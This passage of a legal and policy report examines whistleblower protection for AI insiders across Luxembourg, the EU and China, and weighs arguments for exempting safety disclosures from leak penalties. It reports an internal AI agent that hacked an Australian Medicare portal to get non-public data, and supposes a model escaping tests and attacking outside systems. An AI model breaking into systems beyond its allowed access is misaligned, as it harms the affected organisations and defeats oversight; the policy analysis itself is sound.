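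Luxembourg prosecuted all three men. The courts acquitted Perrin, but in 2016 they convicted Deltour and Halet of offences that included theft and breach of professional secrecy, and gave them suspended prison sentences. On appeal in 2017, Deltour received a shorter suspended sentence and Halet only a fine of €1,000. Luxembourg's highest court set aside Deltour's conviction in 2018 because his whistleblower status had to cover taking the documents as well as disclosing them. The same court upheld the conviction of Halet, whom PwC had already dismissed.

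Halet took his case to the European Court of Human Rights and lost in 2021. He then asked the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that hears the court's most important cases, to reconsider. In February 2023 it ruled for him by 12 votes to five. It agreed with the Luxembourg appeal court on three of the six criteria and disagreed on the other three.

| Criterion | Luxembourg Court of Appeal, 2017 | Grand Chamber, 2023 |
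|---|---|---|
| Channel | Only the press was realistic, because the tax arrangements were legal | Agreed |
| Authenticity | The documents were genuine | Agreed |
| Good faith | Halet did not act for profit or to harm PwC | Agreed |
| Public interest | Small, because the tax returns revealed nothing essential or new | Considerable, because they contributed to a continuing public debate |
| Harm | Damage to PwC outweighed the public interest | Real harm to PwC, its clients and professional secrecy, but less than the public interest |
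| Penalty | A mild fine | Disproportionate, because a criminal conviction could deter other whistleblowers |

The first criterion helps AI insiders whose companies have broken no law. Under it, a whistleblower should normally report to her employer or an authority before going to the press, but there was little point in Halet complaining to PwC about its ordinary, lawful business. An AI researcher could argue the same about a dangerous practice that her company's leaders had openly chosen. The argument would be weaker if the AI Office could act on her report.

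The Grand Chamber held that the public interest in disclosure is greatest for information about illegal acts, lower for acts that are legal but reprehensible, and lowest for matters that are merely controversial. All three kinds of information can be protected, so a disclosure about a lawful but dangerous AI model could be too, which the Whistleblower Directive doesn't guarantee. But the boundaries between these categories are vague, and an insider can't know in advance how much weight a judge will give to a risk that experts disagree about.

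The harm criterion would probably decide most AI cases. The tax returns Halet disclosed embarrassed companies but could not injure anyone. A summary of failed safety tests is similar, but working details of an attack could help criminals. A court would count that harm to the public as well as the harm to the company. The Convention can protect even the disclosure of state secrets, as in 2013, when the court ruled for Constantin Bucur, a Romanian intelligence officer who had revealed illegal phone tapping at a press conference.

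Halet won his case just over ten years after he disclosed the documents, and several courts had ruled against him before then. The judgment awarded him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 for his costs. Someone who must decide this week whether to publish a warning can't rely on this balancing of interests, because experienced judges reached opposite results when they applied it.

If our researcher worked in her company's Paris or Munich office, she could give her manager the bare warning and the test results through the internal channel. She could also send both to the AI Office if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the company was breaching the AI Act. She could add the parts of the training method that were necessary to reveal the breach, but the weights would almost never be necessary, and getting around access controls to copy them could be a separate crime. Telling a member of parliament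 or a journalist would count as public disclosure, so she would have to show an imminent danger or a failure by the authorities. If the model was still in use after attacking outside systems, she would have a good case for imminent danger, at least for disclosing the warning and a summary of the results. Britain's AI Security Institute would be an awkward recipient, because it is neither an authority that an EU state has designated nor a way of informing the public. Its staff might understand the danger better than anyone else she could tell, but to give them secret results she would probably have to rely on the exception in trade secret law or on the Convention.

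## Secrecy and reporting in China

China encourages people to tell the state about dangers, but it can punish them severely for giving secrets to foreigners. An engineer at an AI company in China has a constitutional right to report officials who break the law, and workers in some industries can earn a reward for reporting their employer. But no Chinese statute gives the engineer immunity if she discloses a secret to warn people about an AI system, and the secrecy offences are so broad that she may not know whether she has committed one.

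### State secrets and work secrets

China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), a matter is a state secret if it has a vital bearing on national security and interests, the authorities have identified it as secret through legal procedures, and only a limited number of people may know it for a given period. Such matters can include defence, diplomacy, science, technology and the economy.

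Unlike the American rules on classification, China's secrecy law does not require the government to own, control or have produced the information. If a private company finds that its model can shut down a power grid, the authorities could in principle classify the finding because a leak might harm national security.

The penalties depend mainly on who receives the secret. Article 398 in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), an official translation, sets a maximum of seven years in prison for leaking a state secret. It applies to private citizens as well as officials, and it covers negligent leaks. Article 111 covers supplying a state secret to any organisation, institution or individual overseas, which would include a foreign newspaper or AI safety nonprofit. The usual sentence is five to ten years, but it can be life, and Article 113 allows the death penalty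 in the gravest cases.

Keeping evidence can also be a crime under Article 282, which sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for a person who unlawfully holds documents classified at the higher levels and refuses to explain where they came from.

The 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law added a category called "work secrets". Article 64, in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), describes them as matters that state bodies and related organisations create or obtain in their work, which are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* notes that the law does not clearly define them. The law also sets no penalty for leaking them and leaves the details to separate rules. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the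 category mainly concerns government bodies, whose civil servants already had a duty to keep work secrets. The category probably poses little risk to an engineer at a private company unless she tests models for a ministry.

### Information that nobody has marked

An engineer can't assume that an unmarked report is safe to discuss with a foreigner, even though state bodies and companies that handle state secrets must mark them. In its *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* (2000), the Supreme People's Court told judges to convict a person who supplied an unmarked item to a foreigner if that person knew, or should have known, that it related to national security and interests.

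Someone considering a disclosure may not be able to look up whether the information is secret, because Article 15 of the State Secrets Law requires the authorities to share their detailed lists of secret matters only with the people concerned. If an organisation is unsure whether something is secret, the national or a provincial secrecy administration decides. Under Article 53, the same administrations, whose job is to protect secrets, advise investigators in a leak case on whether the information was a state secret and at what level. Their opinion is decisive, and they give it after the disclosure has happened.

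Often this opinion will only confirm an earlier classification. But defenders of Xue Feng, an American geologist, said that the authorities had classified a database of Chinese oil and gas wells only after he helped his employer, a US energy consultancy, to buy it. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison for obtaining and supplying state secrets.

AI adds another difficulty because, under Article 36, harmless pieces of data can become a state secret when combined. A model that has processed thousands of public documents might identify a power grid's weak points, and an engineer who saves its answer as evidence of danger might be holding a state secret that none of the documents contained.

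### Intelligence and espionage

Article 111 also covers "intelligence", which the court defined as matters that involve national security and interests and that are not public or should not be made public. They do not have to be classified. An engineer who privately sends a foreign institute her company's unpublished test results for a hacking model could therefore commit this offence even if the secrecy administration decides that they were never a state secret.

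The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, is wider still. Article 4 in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) defines espionage to include unlawfully handing over state secrets, intelligence, or any other file, data or object that bears on national security, even if it is not secret. The act must be linked to a foreign party, such as a foreign organisation that arranged the transfer or a Chinese citizen who colluded with one. An engineer who sent an unrequested warning could argue that she had colluded with nobody, but her case would be weaker if she answered follow-up questions from the recipient. If her conduct is not serious enough to be a crime, the state security authorities can still detain her for up to 15 days and fine her.

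Chinese law, like American export law, can treat publication more leniently than a private message. The court's interpretation applies Article 111, which allows a life sentence, to sending a state secret to a foreign body over the internet, but applies Article 398, which has a maximum of seven years, to posting one online for everyone. Article 398 does not mention intelligence. A prosecutor could still argue that the engineer published the information in order to supply it to foreigners.

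### Trade secrets

Most information held by a private AI company is more likely to be a trade secret than a state secret. Article 219 of the Criminal Law, in China Daily's translation, covers people who disclose a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality obligation, if the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or ten if the circumstances are especially serious. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Long, Liu and Jin, 2026) puts the threshold for the higher range at a loss or illegal gain of more than 3 million yuan (roughly $420,000), and a leaked training method could easily be worth that much.

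Unlike its American counterpart, the Chinese offence does not require an intention to benefit anyone economically. An engineer who gives a newspaper a training method for unselfish reasons is therefore at greater risk of prosecution in China than in the United States. Companies also have a practical reason to involve the police. Long and colleagues note that the police can collect evidence more effectively than a private party.

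In 2021, Article 219-1 (219a in the official translation) made it a separate offence to supply trade secrets to an overseas institution, organisation or individual. The maximum sentence is five years, or longer in serious cases. National Law Review compares it to the US Economic Espionage Act, under which Linwei Ding was prosecuted over files he took for companies in China. But the American espionage offence requires a link to a foreign government, while the Chinese one can cover supplying secrets to any foreign customer, journalist or researcher.

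The published cases involve money rather than safety. The law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner describes the case of a man named Zheng, who had worked for a storage company and later gave paid interviews as an expert on it. He allegedly passed its trade secrets to a consultancy, knowing that the real client was overseas. The text of Article 219-1 has no exception for a safety warning to a foreign institute, though such a warning would be quite different from what Zheng allegedly did.

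The table gives the heaviest penalty for each kind of information.

| Information | Disclosure within China | Disclosure to a foreign recipient |
|---|---|---|
| State secret | 7 years | Life, or death in the gravest cases |
| "Intelligence" that is not a state secret | No separate offence in these provisions | Life, or death in the gravest cases |
| Other material related to national security | No separate offence in these provisions | 15 days' detention and a fine, if the conduct is espionage but not a crime |
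| Work secret | None in the State Secrets Law; discipline for civil servants | The same, unless it also falls into another category |
| Trade secret | 10 years | 5 years, or more if the case is serious |

China's nearest equivalent to a public-interest defence is the general rule on necessity. Article 21 of the Criminal Law excuses a person who causes harm when there is no other way to protect the public from a danger already under way. It might help an engineer who publishes the details of an attack while a model is carrying it out, but it is unlikely to cover a warning about a future model. In 2020 the market regulator proposed trade secret rules with an exception for disclosures necessary to protect public safety or expose a crime. The exception would not change the wording of Article 219, which makes trade secret infringement a crime, but a court might take it into account.

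### Export controls and travel limits

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. They are part of a draft revision that would add 40 technologies to its export catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or critical information infrastructure. Companies could export restricted technology with a licence.

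The proposal has large exemptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' access to a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The controls also exclude technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. It set a November 15 deadline for public comment. Exporters must register certain transfers until final rules are in place.

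These exemptions help safety work. A foreign institute could test a Chinese model over the internet without anyone exporting the technology, and a Chinese researcher could discuss the flaws of a model whose weights her company had published. But the exemption covers only technology that is already public. An unpublished Chinese training method would stay controlled until someone lawfully released it, whereas American rules can also exempt a manuscript being sent to a publisher.

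The catalogue is also aimed more at business than at warnings. Chinese law defines a technology export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. An engineer who sends a foreign institute a one-page warning is probably doing none of these, and the warning may contain no technology, but a long technical exchange could look like cooperation. According to AsiaOne, one of the ministry's aims is to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. An insider who discovers that a system poses this danger may therefore hold some of her company's most tightly controlled knowledge.

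Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country. But the government had been considering tighter controls for months. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* notes that the limits under discussion could have covered open-weight models, which the October draft mostly leaves out.

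China has also reportedly restricted overseas travel by some AI staff. Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from May that some employees of private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, need official approval to go abroad. Officials choose them by their importance to national technology priorities as well as by job title. The State Secrets Law already requires approval for people in classified posts, and restricts their travel for a period after they leave those posts. China's exit law also lets the government stop any citizen whose departure might endanger national security. The authorities have not published the criteria for AI staff, so a researcher can't know whether officials would stop her from attending a conference abroad if she criticised her company.

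### Who protects a person who reports

Article 41 of China's constitution gives citizens the right to report state bodies and officials that break the law or neglect their duties. It forbids retaliation against people who make such reports, and it forbids fabricating facts to frame someone. Under Article 254 of the Criminal Law, an official who abuses his power to retaliate against someone for reporting wrongdoing faces up to seven years in prison. An engineer could rely on these rules if she reported a regulator for ignoring a dangerous model. They help her much less against her own employer, because the constitutional right covers reports about the state, and only officials can commit the crime of retaliation.

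Workplace safety law gives employees more protection. They may criticise or report safety problems at their company, and the company cannot legally cut their pay or end their contract for doing so. Under rules from 2018, a person who reports a serious hazard or a concealed accident can receive up to 300,000 yuan, and the authorities must keep the person's identity confidential. In 2020, the Ministry of Emergency Management added rules specifically for reports by employees.

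The Food Safety Law similarly requires the authorities to reward people whose reports prove true and to keep their details confidential. It also bars employers from dismissing employees or changing their contracts for reporting the employer. Since December 2021, the market regulator has offered up to 1 million yuan for reports of major violations involving food, medicines and some other products, with better terms for insiders.

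These rules are more generous than much of American law in that a worker can receive money for preventing an accident. The State Council, China's cabinet, seemed to want a broader system in 2019, when it called for "whistleblower" and internal reporter schemes that would heavily reward and strictly protect people who exposed serious violations or major hidden risks. Because the schemes would cover risks, a report would not have to involve a breach of the law. But this was guidance to government departments, and it gave employees no right they could enforce in court.

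### Whether this covers AI developers

No national AI rule appears to extend the rewards or the ban on dismissal in these industries to AI developers. The rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let users complain to the authorities about a service that violates them, but do not mention employees who report their own company. They also exclude models that a company has not offered to the public in China, so they would not cover an unreleased model that had escaped during a test.

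The Cybersecurity Law is more useful because it lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security, and it requires the authority that receives the report to keep the person's information confidential and protect their lawful rights. A model that attacks other companies' computers fits well within the conduct that can be reported. But the law does not expressly forbid employers to dismiss people who report. The version in force since January 2026 has a new Article 20 on AI. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* says the article provides for stronger risk prevention and supervision but creates no detailed duties for companies. China's plans include AI legislation, but it has not published an official draft of a general AI law, so lawmakers could still add protection for insiders.

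In April 2026, ten government agencies issued rules on the ethical review of AI research. China's ethics review system relies mainly on institutions to review their own work, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). An engineer can take a concern to her company's reviewers, but this is of limited help if the company's leaders have already decided to continue the work.

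Ordinary employment law gives whistleblowers some protection. A Chinese employer needs a legal ground to dismiss someone, and a worker who wins a case can ask for her job back or for double the usual severance pay. But a serious breach of company rules is a legal ground for dismissal, and a company can easily describe copying a test report as a serious breach.

China's rules on software flaws show a strong state preference for being told first. Since September 2021, companies that learn of a flaw in their own network products have had to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Nobody may give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, software that millions of systems use. The company reported the flaw to the American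 foundation that maintains Log4j, which was normal practice among security researchers. The ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

An engineer in Hangzhou who wants to report the escaping model should therefore start with her manager or the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, and disclose only the warning and the test results. If any of the material might be a state secret, even the regulator may need authorisation to see it, and it would be safer to ask the secrecy administration. A deputy of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, can raise a concern with the government, but the secrecy laws do not exempt disclosures to deputies. A foreign safety institute is the most dangerous of the likely recipients, because several of the most serious offences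 apply only to disclosures to foreigners. Using the EU's whistleblower tool carries an additional risk. China's Data Security Law forbids people to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval, and a prosecutor might count the EU's AI Office as such a body.

### The accusations about Huawei's Pangu model

An anonymous post in July 2025 is the closest China has come to a public case of AI whistleblowing. Huawei had just published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, one of its language models. On July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub, an American code-sharing site, claiming that the model was suspiciously similar to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights and took this as evidence that Huawei had built on Qwen instead of training its own model from scratch.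 Other developers doubted that this statistic could prove copying.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the claim the next day. The lab said that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that it had followed the licences for the open-source code it used. Someone who claimed to work on the Pangu team then published a longer post on GitHub. The writer accused a group inside the lab of repackaging competitors' models as Huawei's own, and described the frustration of colleagues who had trained models honestly on Huawei's chips. Huawei's earlier denial had responded to the statistical analysis, and the company is not known to have published a detailed reply to the post or the results of an investigation.

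The post alleged dishonesty rather than danger, so it is an imperfect test case for safety reporting, but its author faced many of the same legal risks as someone reporting a danger. An account of how a team trained its models could contain trade secrets, and a prosecutor might argue that posting it on an American site supplied those secrets to foreigners. If the claims were false, the author could also have committed a crime under Article 221, which sets a maximum of two years in prison for fabricating facts that damage a company's reputation and cause heavy losses. The rules for workplace and food safety would not have protected the author.

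A Huawei employee also had a specific reason to stay anonymous. In 2018 police in Shenzhen detained Li Hongyuan, who had left the company after reporting suspected fraud in his department. Huawei had accused him of extortion over his severance pay. Prosecutors released him after 251 days for insufficient evidence, and the state compensated him. Huawei said it had a duty to report suspected crimes and that Li could sue if he felt wronged. The case doesn't prove retaliation, because the dispute was about money as well as his report, but it could still discourage employees from accusing the company openly.

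Anonymity seems to have protected the Pangu author, since there is no public report that anyone identified or charged this person. It also meant that nobody could confirm that the author worked at Huawei. But outsiders could examine the published weights, which they could not have done with an unreleased model.

### The reprimand of Li Wenliang

Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a private group of former classmates on December 30, 2019 that seven people from a local seafood market had SARS. He asked them to warn their families without spreading the message, but screenshots of it spread. On January 3 the police made him sign a letter of reprimand accusing him of making untrue statements that had "severely disturbed the social order". He later caught the new coronavirus from a patient and died on February 7, 2020.

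His warning wrongly identified the disease as SARS, when it was a new coronavirus related to SARS. He corrected this within about an hour, but the police treated the mistake as a rumour. A standard of reasonable belief would have protected him, because he had seen a laboratory report that named SARS.

On the day Li sent his message, Wuhan's health authorities told hospitals that nobody could release information about the treatment of patients without permission, though secrecy law played no direct part in his reprimand. Li had not gone to the press. He was warning other doctors who needed to protect themselves, so a law that protects only reports to the authorities would not have helped him.

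The central government later took his side. In March 2020 investigators from the National Supervisory Commission, its anti-corruption body, found the reprimand improper. The Wuhan police withdrew it, apologised to his family and disciplined two officers. In January the Supreme People's Court had published an article arguing that the public might have benefited from believing the "rumour". In 2025 China revised its infectious disease law to reward people who report outbreaks promptly and to spare them liability if a suspected outbreak turns out not to be one. AI engineers need a similar rule, but this one covers only disease.

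### The case for official channels

Chinese officials have a reasonable argument for sending warnings through the state. A regulator can check a frightening claim before it causes panic, and can order a company to fix the problem while keeping the details from criminals. This argument is stronger for AI than it was for the outbreak in Wuhan. Doctors could protect themselves once they knew about the disease, whereas a published description of a model's attack might help people repeat it. AsiaOne reports that China and the United States set up a channel in September 2026 for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. An engineer's warning to her own government could in principle reach the other government through this channel without her committing a crime.

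The weakness is that the outcome depends on the official who receives the report. Local officials may want to protect an important company or hide their own mistakes, and an insider who loses confidence in them has no lawful way to take secret evidence to the press or abroad. CECC's *Silencing Critics by Exploiting National Security and State Secrets Laws*, from a US congressional commission on China, reproduces a rule that anyone who wants to give a foreign news organisation a report on subjects such as technology must first get approval from their own organisation. Under this rule, an engineer who wanted to expose her employer in the foreign press would need its permission.

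Critics also object that the state can hide dangers by classifying them. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision kept the old, broad definition of a state secret. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, records a more encouraging change in 2005, when the government declassified death tolls from natural disasters such as floods. Publishing these figures did no obvious harm to national security, which suggests that the government had been classifying too much.

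It is hard to judge how often these laws silence people in AI, because Chinese courts hear state secrets cases behind closed doors and there is no public record of a prosecution over an AI safety warning. Some reports may have reached regulators and led to quiet corrections, as the official system is meant to work, while others may have ended with an employee being dismissed or questioned by police without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

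## The arguments over exempting safety disclosures from leak penalties

Insiders in the United States, the European Union and China can give officials some warnings, but all three legal systems also punish disclosures that might prevent harm. A safety exemption, often called a carve-out, is a clause that excludes some safety disclosures from a secrecy offence. Congress could add one to existing laws, such as those on trade secrets, or to a future law criminalizing leaks of AI secrets. The exemption could protect only reports to the government or also disclosures to the public, and the arguments differ considerably between the two.

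The case for an exemption has four premises:

1. Insiders see dangers first.
2. Companies and regulators do not reliably reveal those dangers in time.
3. The threat of punishment silences some people who would otherwise report.
4. A limited exemption would bring more useful reports than harmful leaks.

The argument needs all four. If the threat of punishment silenced nobody, for example, an exemption would free nobody to speak.

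### Whether insiders see dangers first

Sayidali and colleagues write that AI employees "see AI's risks first", and evidence from other industries mostly supports them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases picked at random from two lists of well-known whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the whistleblower, their motives, the organisation and the wrongdoing. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and almost three-quarters are American.

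At least 90% of these whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and most of those were mid-level employees or executives. The clear exceptions were Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who exposed the energy company Pacific Gas and Electric. The SEC found that a lower share of its own whistleblowers, 62%, were insiders.

These figures show who reports a problem, which can differ from who notices it. Outsiders can find flaws in a released model, but they can't test an unreleased one without permission, so the premise is nearly certain for unreleased models. The main exception would be a victim who notices an attack by such a model, though victims don't always notice.

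### The Medicare breach and the second premise

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government learned of it from the company nearly three months later. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and it was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to the government, the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

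| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a government inbox for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the security hole |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
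| By September 24 | The government tells the public |

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was angry about the delay. The delay had several causes, and a safety exemption could have helped with only some of them. For almost two months, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, so an exemption could not have helped anyone there report it. Its security team found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted by Information Age.

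The next four weeks are better evidence for the premise, because people at OpenAI knew and the Australian government did not. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An employee could have sent a two-line warning in August. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted to, and an American exemption would have protected that warning only if it covered disclosures to foreign governments, which the existing trade secret immunity does not.

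The Australian government caused the rest of the delay. Services Australia checked the inbox only once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Governments, like companies, want to choose when bad news comes out, and Information Age also found that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to reveal it.

The known harm was small, and one breach can't show how often companies delay. In the same year OpenAI and Anthropic promptly told the US government about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography. Companies sometimes reveal dangers in time, but the premise is only that they don't do so reliably, and the Medicare breach is good evidence for that.

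### Whether the threat of punishment silences people

Whistleblowers have good reason to expect punishment. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30, between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the range reflects cases with missing information). Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half.

The study offers less support for the claim that criminal penalties in particular keep people quiet. Beri and Baker looked for the worries that each whistleblower had to overcome. They found fear of losing social standing in at least 47% of cases, fear of retaliation in at least 43%, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 40%. They found fear of legal consequences in only five cases (17%), found no such fear in 12, and could not tell in the other 13.

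However, everyone in the sample spoke up, with some success. The study can show which fears people overcame but not how many people those fears stopped, since someone who kept quiet for fear of prison would not be on a list of notable whistleblowers. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem, and also that famous cases may not be typical and 30 is a small sample. They tried to compensate by collecting information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but it was too sparse to publish.

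Surveys of AI staff could fill this gap but have not yet done so. AIWI, the group that supports AI whistleblowers, worked with Coventry University on an anonymous survey of employees at six leading companies, including questions about what stops them from speaking up. AIWI was still collecting answers in June 2026. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. A safety exemption would not remove that fear, because it would protect workers from legal penalties but not from the disapproval of colleagues if they delayed a product.

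Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that staff at Google DeepMind in London were growing frustrated with legally binding limits on what they could say in public. LawAI argues in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that a confidentiality agreement can be a powerful deterrent even when a court might refuse to enforce it. A criminal law can surely deter employees in the same way, even when it might not apply to what they disclose.

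Punishment therefore very likely silences some people, but the evidence suggests that employers and colleagues deter them more than prosecutors do. An exemption from criminal penalties would free fewer people to speak than its supporters might hope, unless Congress also protected them from retaliation. A new leak law could change this balance, because it would make insiders fear prison, which few of them do today.

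### Whether an exemption would do more good than harm

Nobody has measured what happens when a country exempts safety warnings from a secrecy law. The closest evidence comes from research on paying whistleblowers. Economists generally assume that people report when they expect to gain more than they lose, counting moral satisfaction as a gain. Rewards increase the gain and exemptions reduce the loss, so if people respond to rewards, they will probably respond to exemptions too.

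Whistleblowers do seem to respond to rewards. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that financial rewards make people in experiments more likely to report wrongdoing. They also draw on a model by the economist Givati, in which the best reward is larger when the wrongdoer gains more from breaking the law and when the whistleblower loses more by reporting it. Both the gains and the losses are high in AI, where staff may give up extremely well-paid careers. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers might need more. They would keep the reward below the penalty, because otherwise a company and an employee could break the law together, collect the reward and split the profit.

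Rewards might weaken whistleblowers' moral motives, though experiments conflict on whether they do. This effect would matter in AI if AI whistleblowers resemble those in the sample, at least 87% of whom acted partly for moral reasons. Exempting safety disclosures from leak penalties avoids the problem because it involves no payment.

Rewards and exemptions could both attract false or worthless reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Its whistleblower programme still recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, so an office can do a lot of good even if most of its tips produce no result. Givati's model suggests that false tips do serious damage only when officials believe them. If a regulator often punished innocent companies, companies might expect to be fined whether or not they obeyed the law, and so have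 less reason to obey it.

The research on rewards supports an exemption for reports to the government far better than one for publication, because a regulator can discard a mistaken report, whereas nobody can withdraw it once it is published.

An exemption could also deter companies from hiding dangers, since any employee who knew about one might report it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider narrow, confidential whistleblower programmes as a way to catch countries that break an agreement on AI. They think such programmes would be fairly simple to set up, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. Likewise, a company would find it much harder to hide a dangerous training run that hundreds of people worked on than a test result that three executives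 agreed to ignore.

### The case against an exemption

The opposing case also has four premises:

1. Stolen AI knowledge can itself cause a catastrophe.
2. An insider cannot judge how much harm a release would do.
3. Spies and disgruntled staff would claim the exemption.
4. Confidential channels are enough.

These premises are more independent of one another than those in favour. Someone could reject an exemption because of spies alone.

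### Whether stolen knowledge is too dangerous

If a model can help people make biological weapons, anyone who steals it or learns how to build it could cause the disaster that a whistleblower wants to prevent. LawAI, which favours stronger protection, warns that an overly broad law could endanger the public by protecting disclosures that help hostile governments or criminals copy a dangerous ability. Theft is a real threat. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that hackers had recently taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI developers.

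John Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned a House subcommittee in May 2025 that rules forcing AI companies to disclose too much would expose their trade secrets. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, argued at the same hearing that the United States could protect secrets and still learn more about what AI companies were building.

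Villasenor's main example was a 2023 executive order, since revoked, that would have made some companies tell the government how they protected their model weights. He said that such a government database would become a target list for foreign spies, and that "those databases would get hacked", according to the transcript in the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025). Hackers had already stolen the personal data of 21.5 million people from US government computers.

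Villasenor (2025) did not discuss whistleblowers in *Testimony for a hearing on Trade Secrets*, and his argument applies to them only in part. He was most concerned about rules that demand details of an AI system before there is any sign of a flaw, and an insider who reports a failed safety test already has such a sign. He also accepted that some disclosure to the government may be necessary, though he wanted strict limits and an express promise of confidentiality, and he said companies should not use trade secrets to avoid liability. But a collection of whistleblower reports would also be a tempting target. It would hold fewer secrets than an industry-wide database, but it might include the worst flaws of the most powerful models.

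Toner answered the worry about theft by separating two kinds of information. She told the subcommittee that the secrets most worth protecting are the models, the methods and data used to build them, and the hardware. Governments and the public, she said, most need information such as test results, the goals that companies train their models to pursue, and how companies manage risk. She corrected a congressman who listed training data among the things she wanted companies to disclose. She saw little overlap between the two kinds of information. Where they do overlap, she suggested that companies share the information with the government through secure channels, or with outside auditors who work inside the company under a confidentiality agreement. She also suggested that Congress could protect whistleblowers.

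Her Senate testimony in April 2026 went further on whistleblowers, listing their reports among the information that would be valuable to share and calling on Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. She also pointed out that a company's secrets can already be stolen from the company. Sharing them with a government office should therefore be judged by how much risk the additional copy adds, which depends on how well the office protects it.

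Villasenor and Toner disagree less than their opening statements suggest. When a congressman asked whether disclosure rules could avoid touching trade secrets, Villasenor said they generally could, but that it depended on the industry. They still differ over test results. Toner would include them in what is shared, while Villasenor wrote in a statement that knowledge from testing about how to improve a system could be a trade secret. Both can be right about the same report if it contains engineering detail as well as the result.

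Toner is more persuasive about warnings in general. A regulator can usually understand that a model is dangerous without learning how to build it. The cryptography findings are an important exception, because an attacker could learn where to look from the warning itself. The danger of theft is therefore a reason to send the government as little detail as possible and to store it well, and a strong reason not to let any exemption cover the publication of technical details.

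### Whether an insider can judge the harm

An employee usually knows her own part of a project and may not know what information a competitor or a foreign intelligence service lacks. Toner's Senate testimony describes valuable research secrets that fit in a few sentences, or even one. A careful engineer could therefore remove the code and data from a document and still leave in its most valuable sentence.

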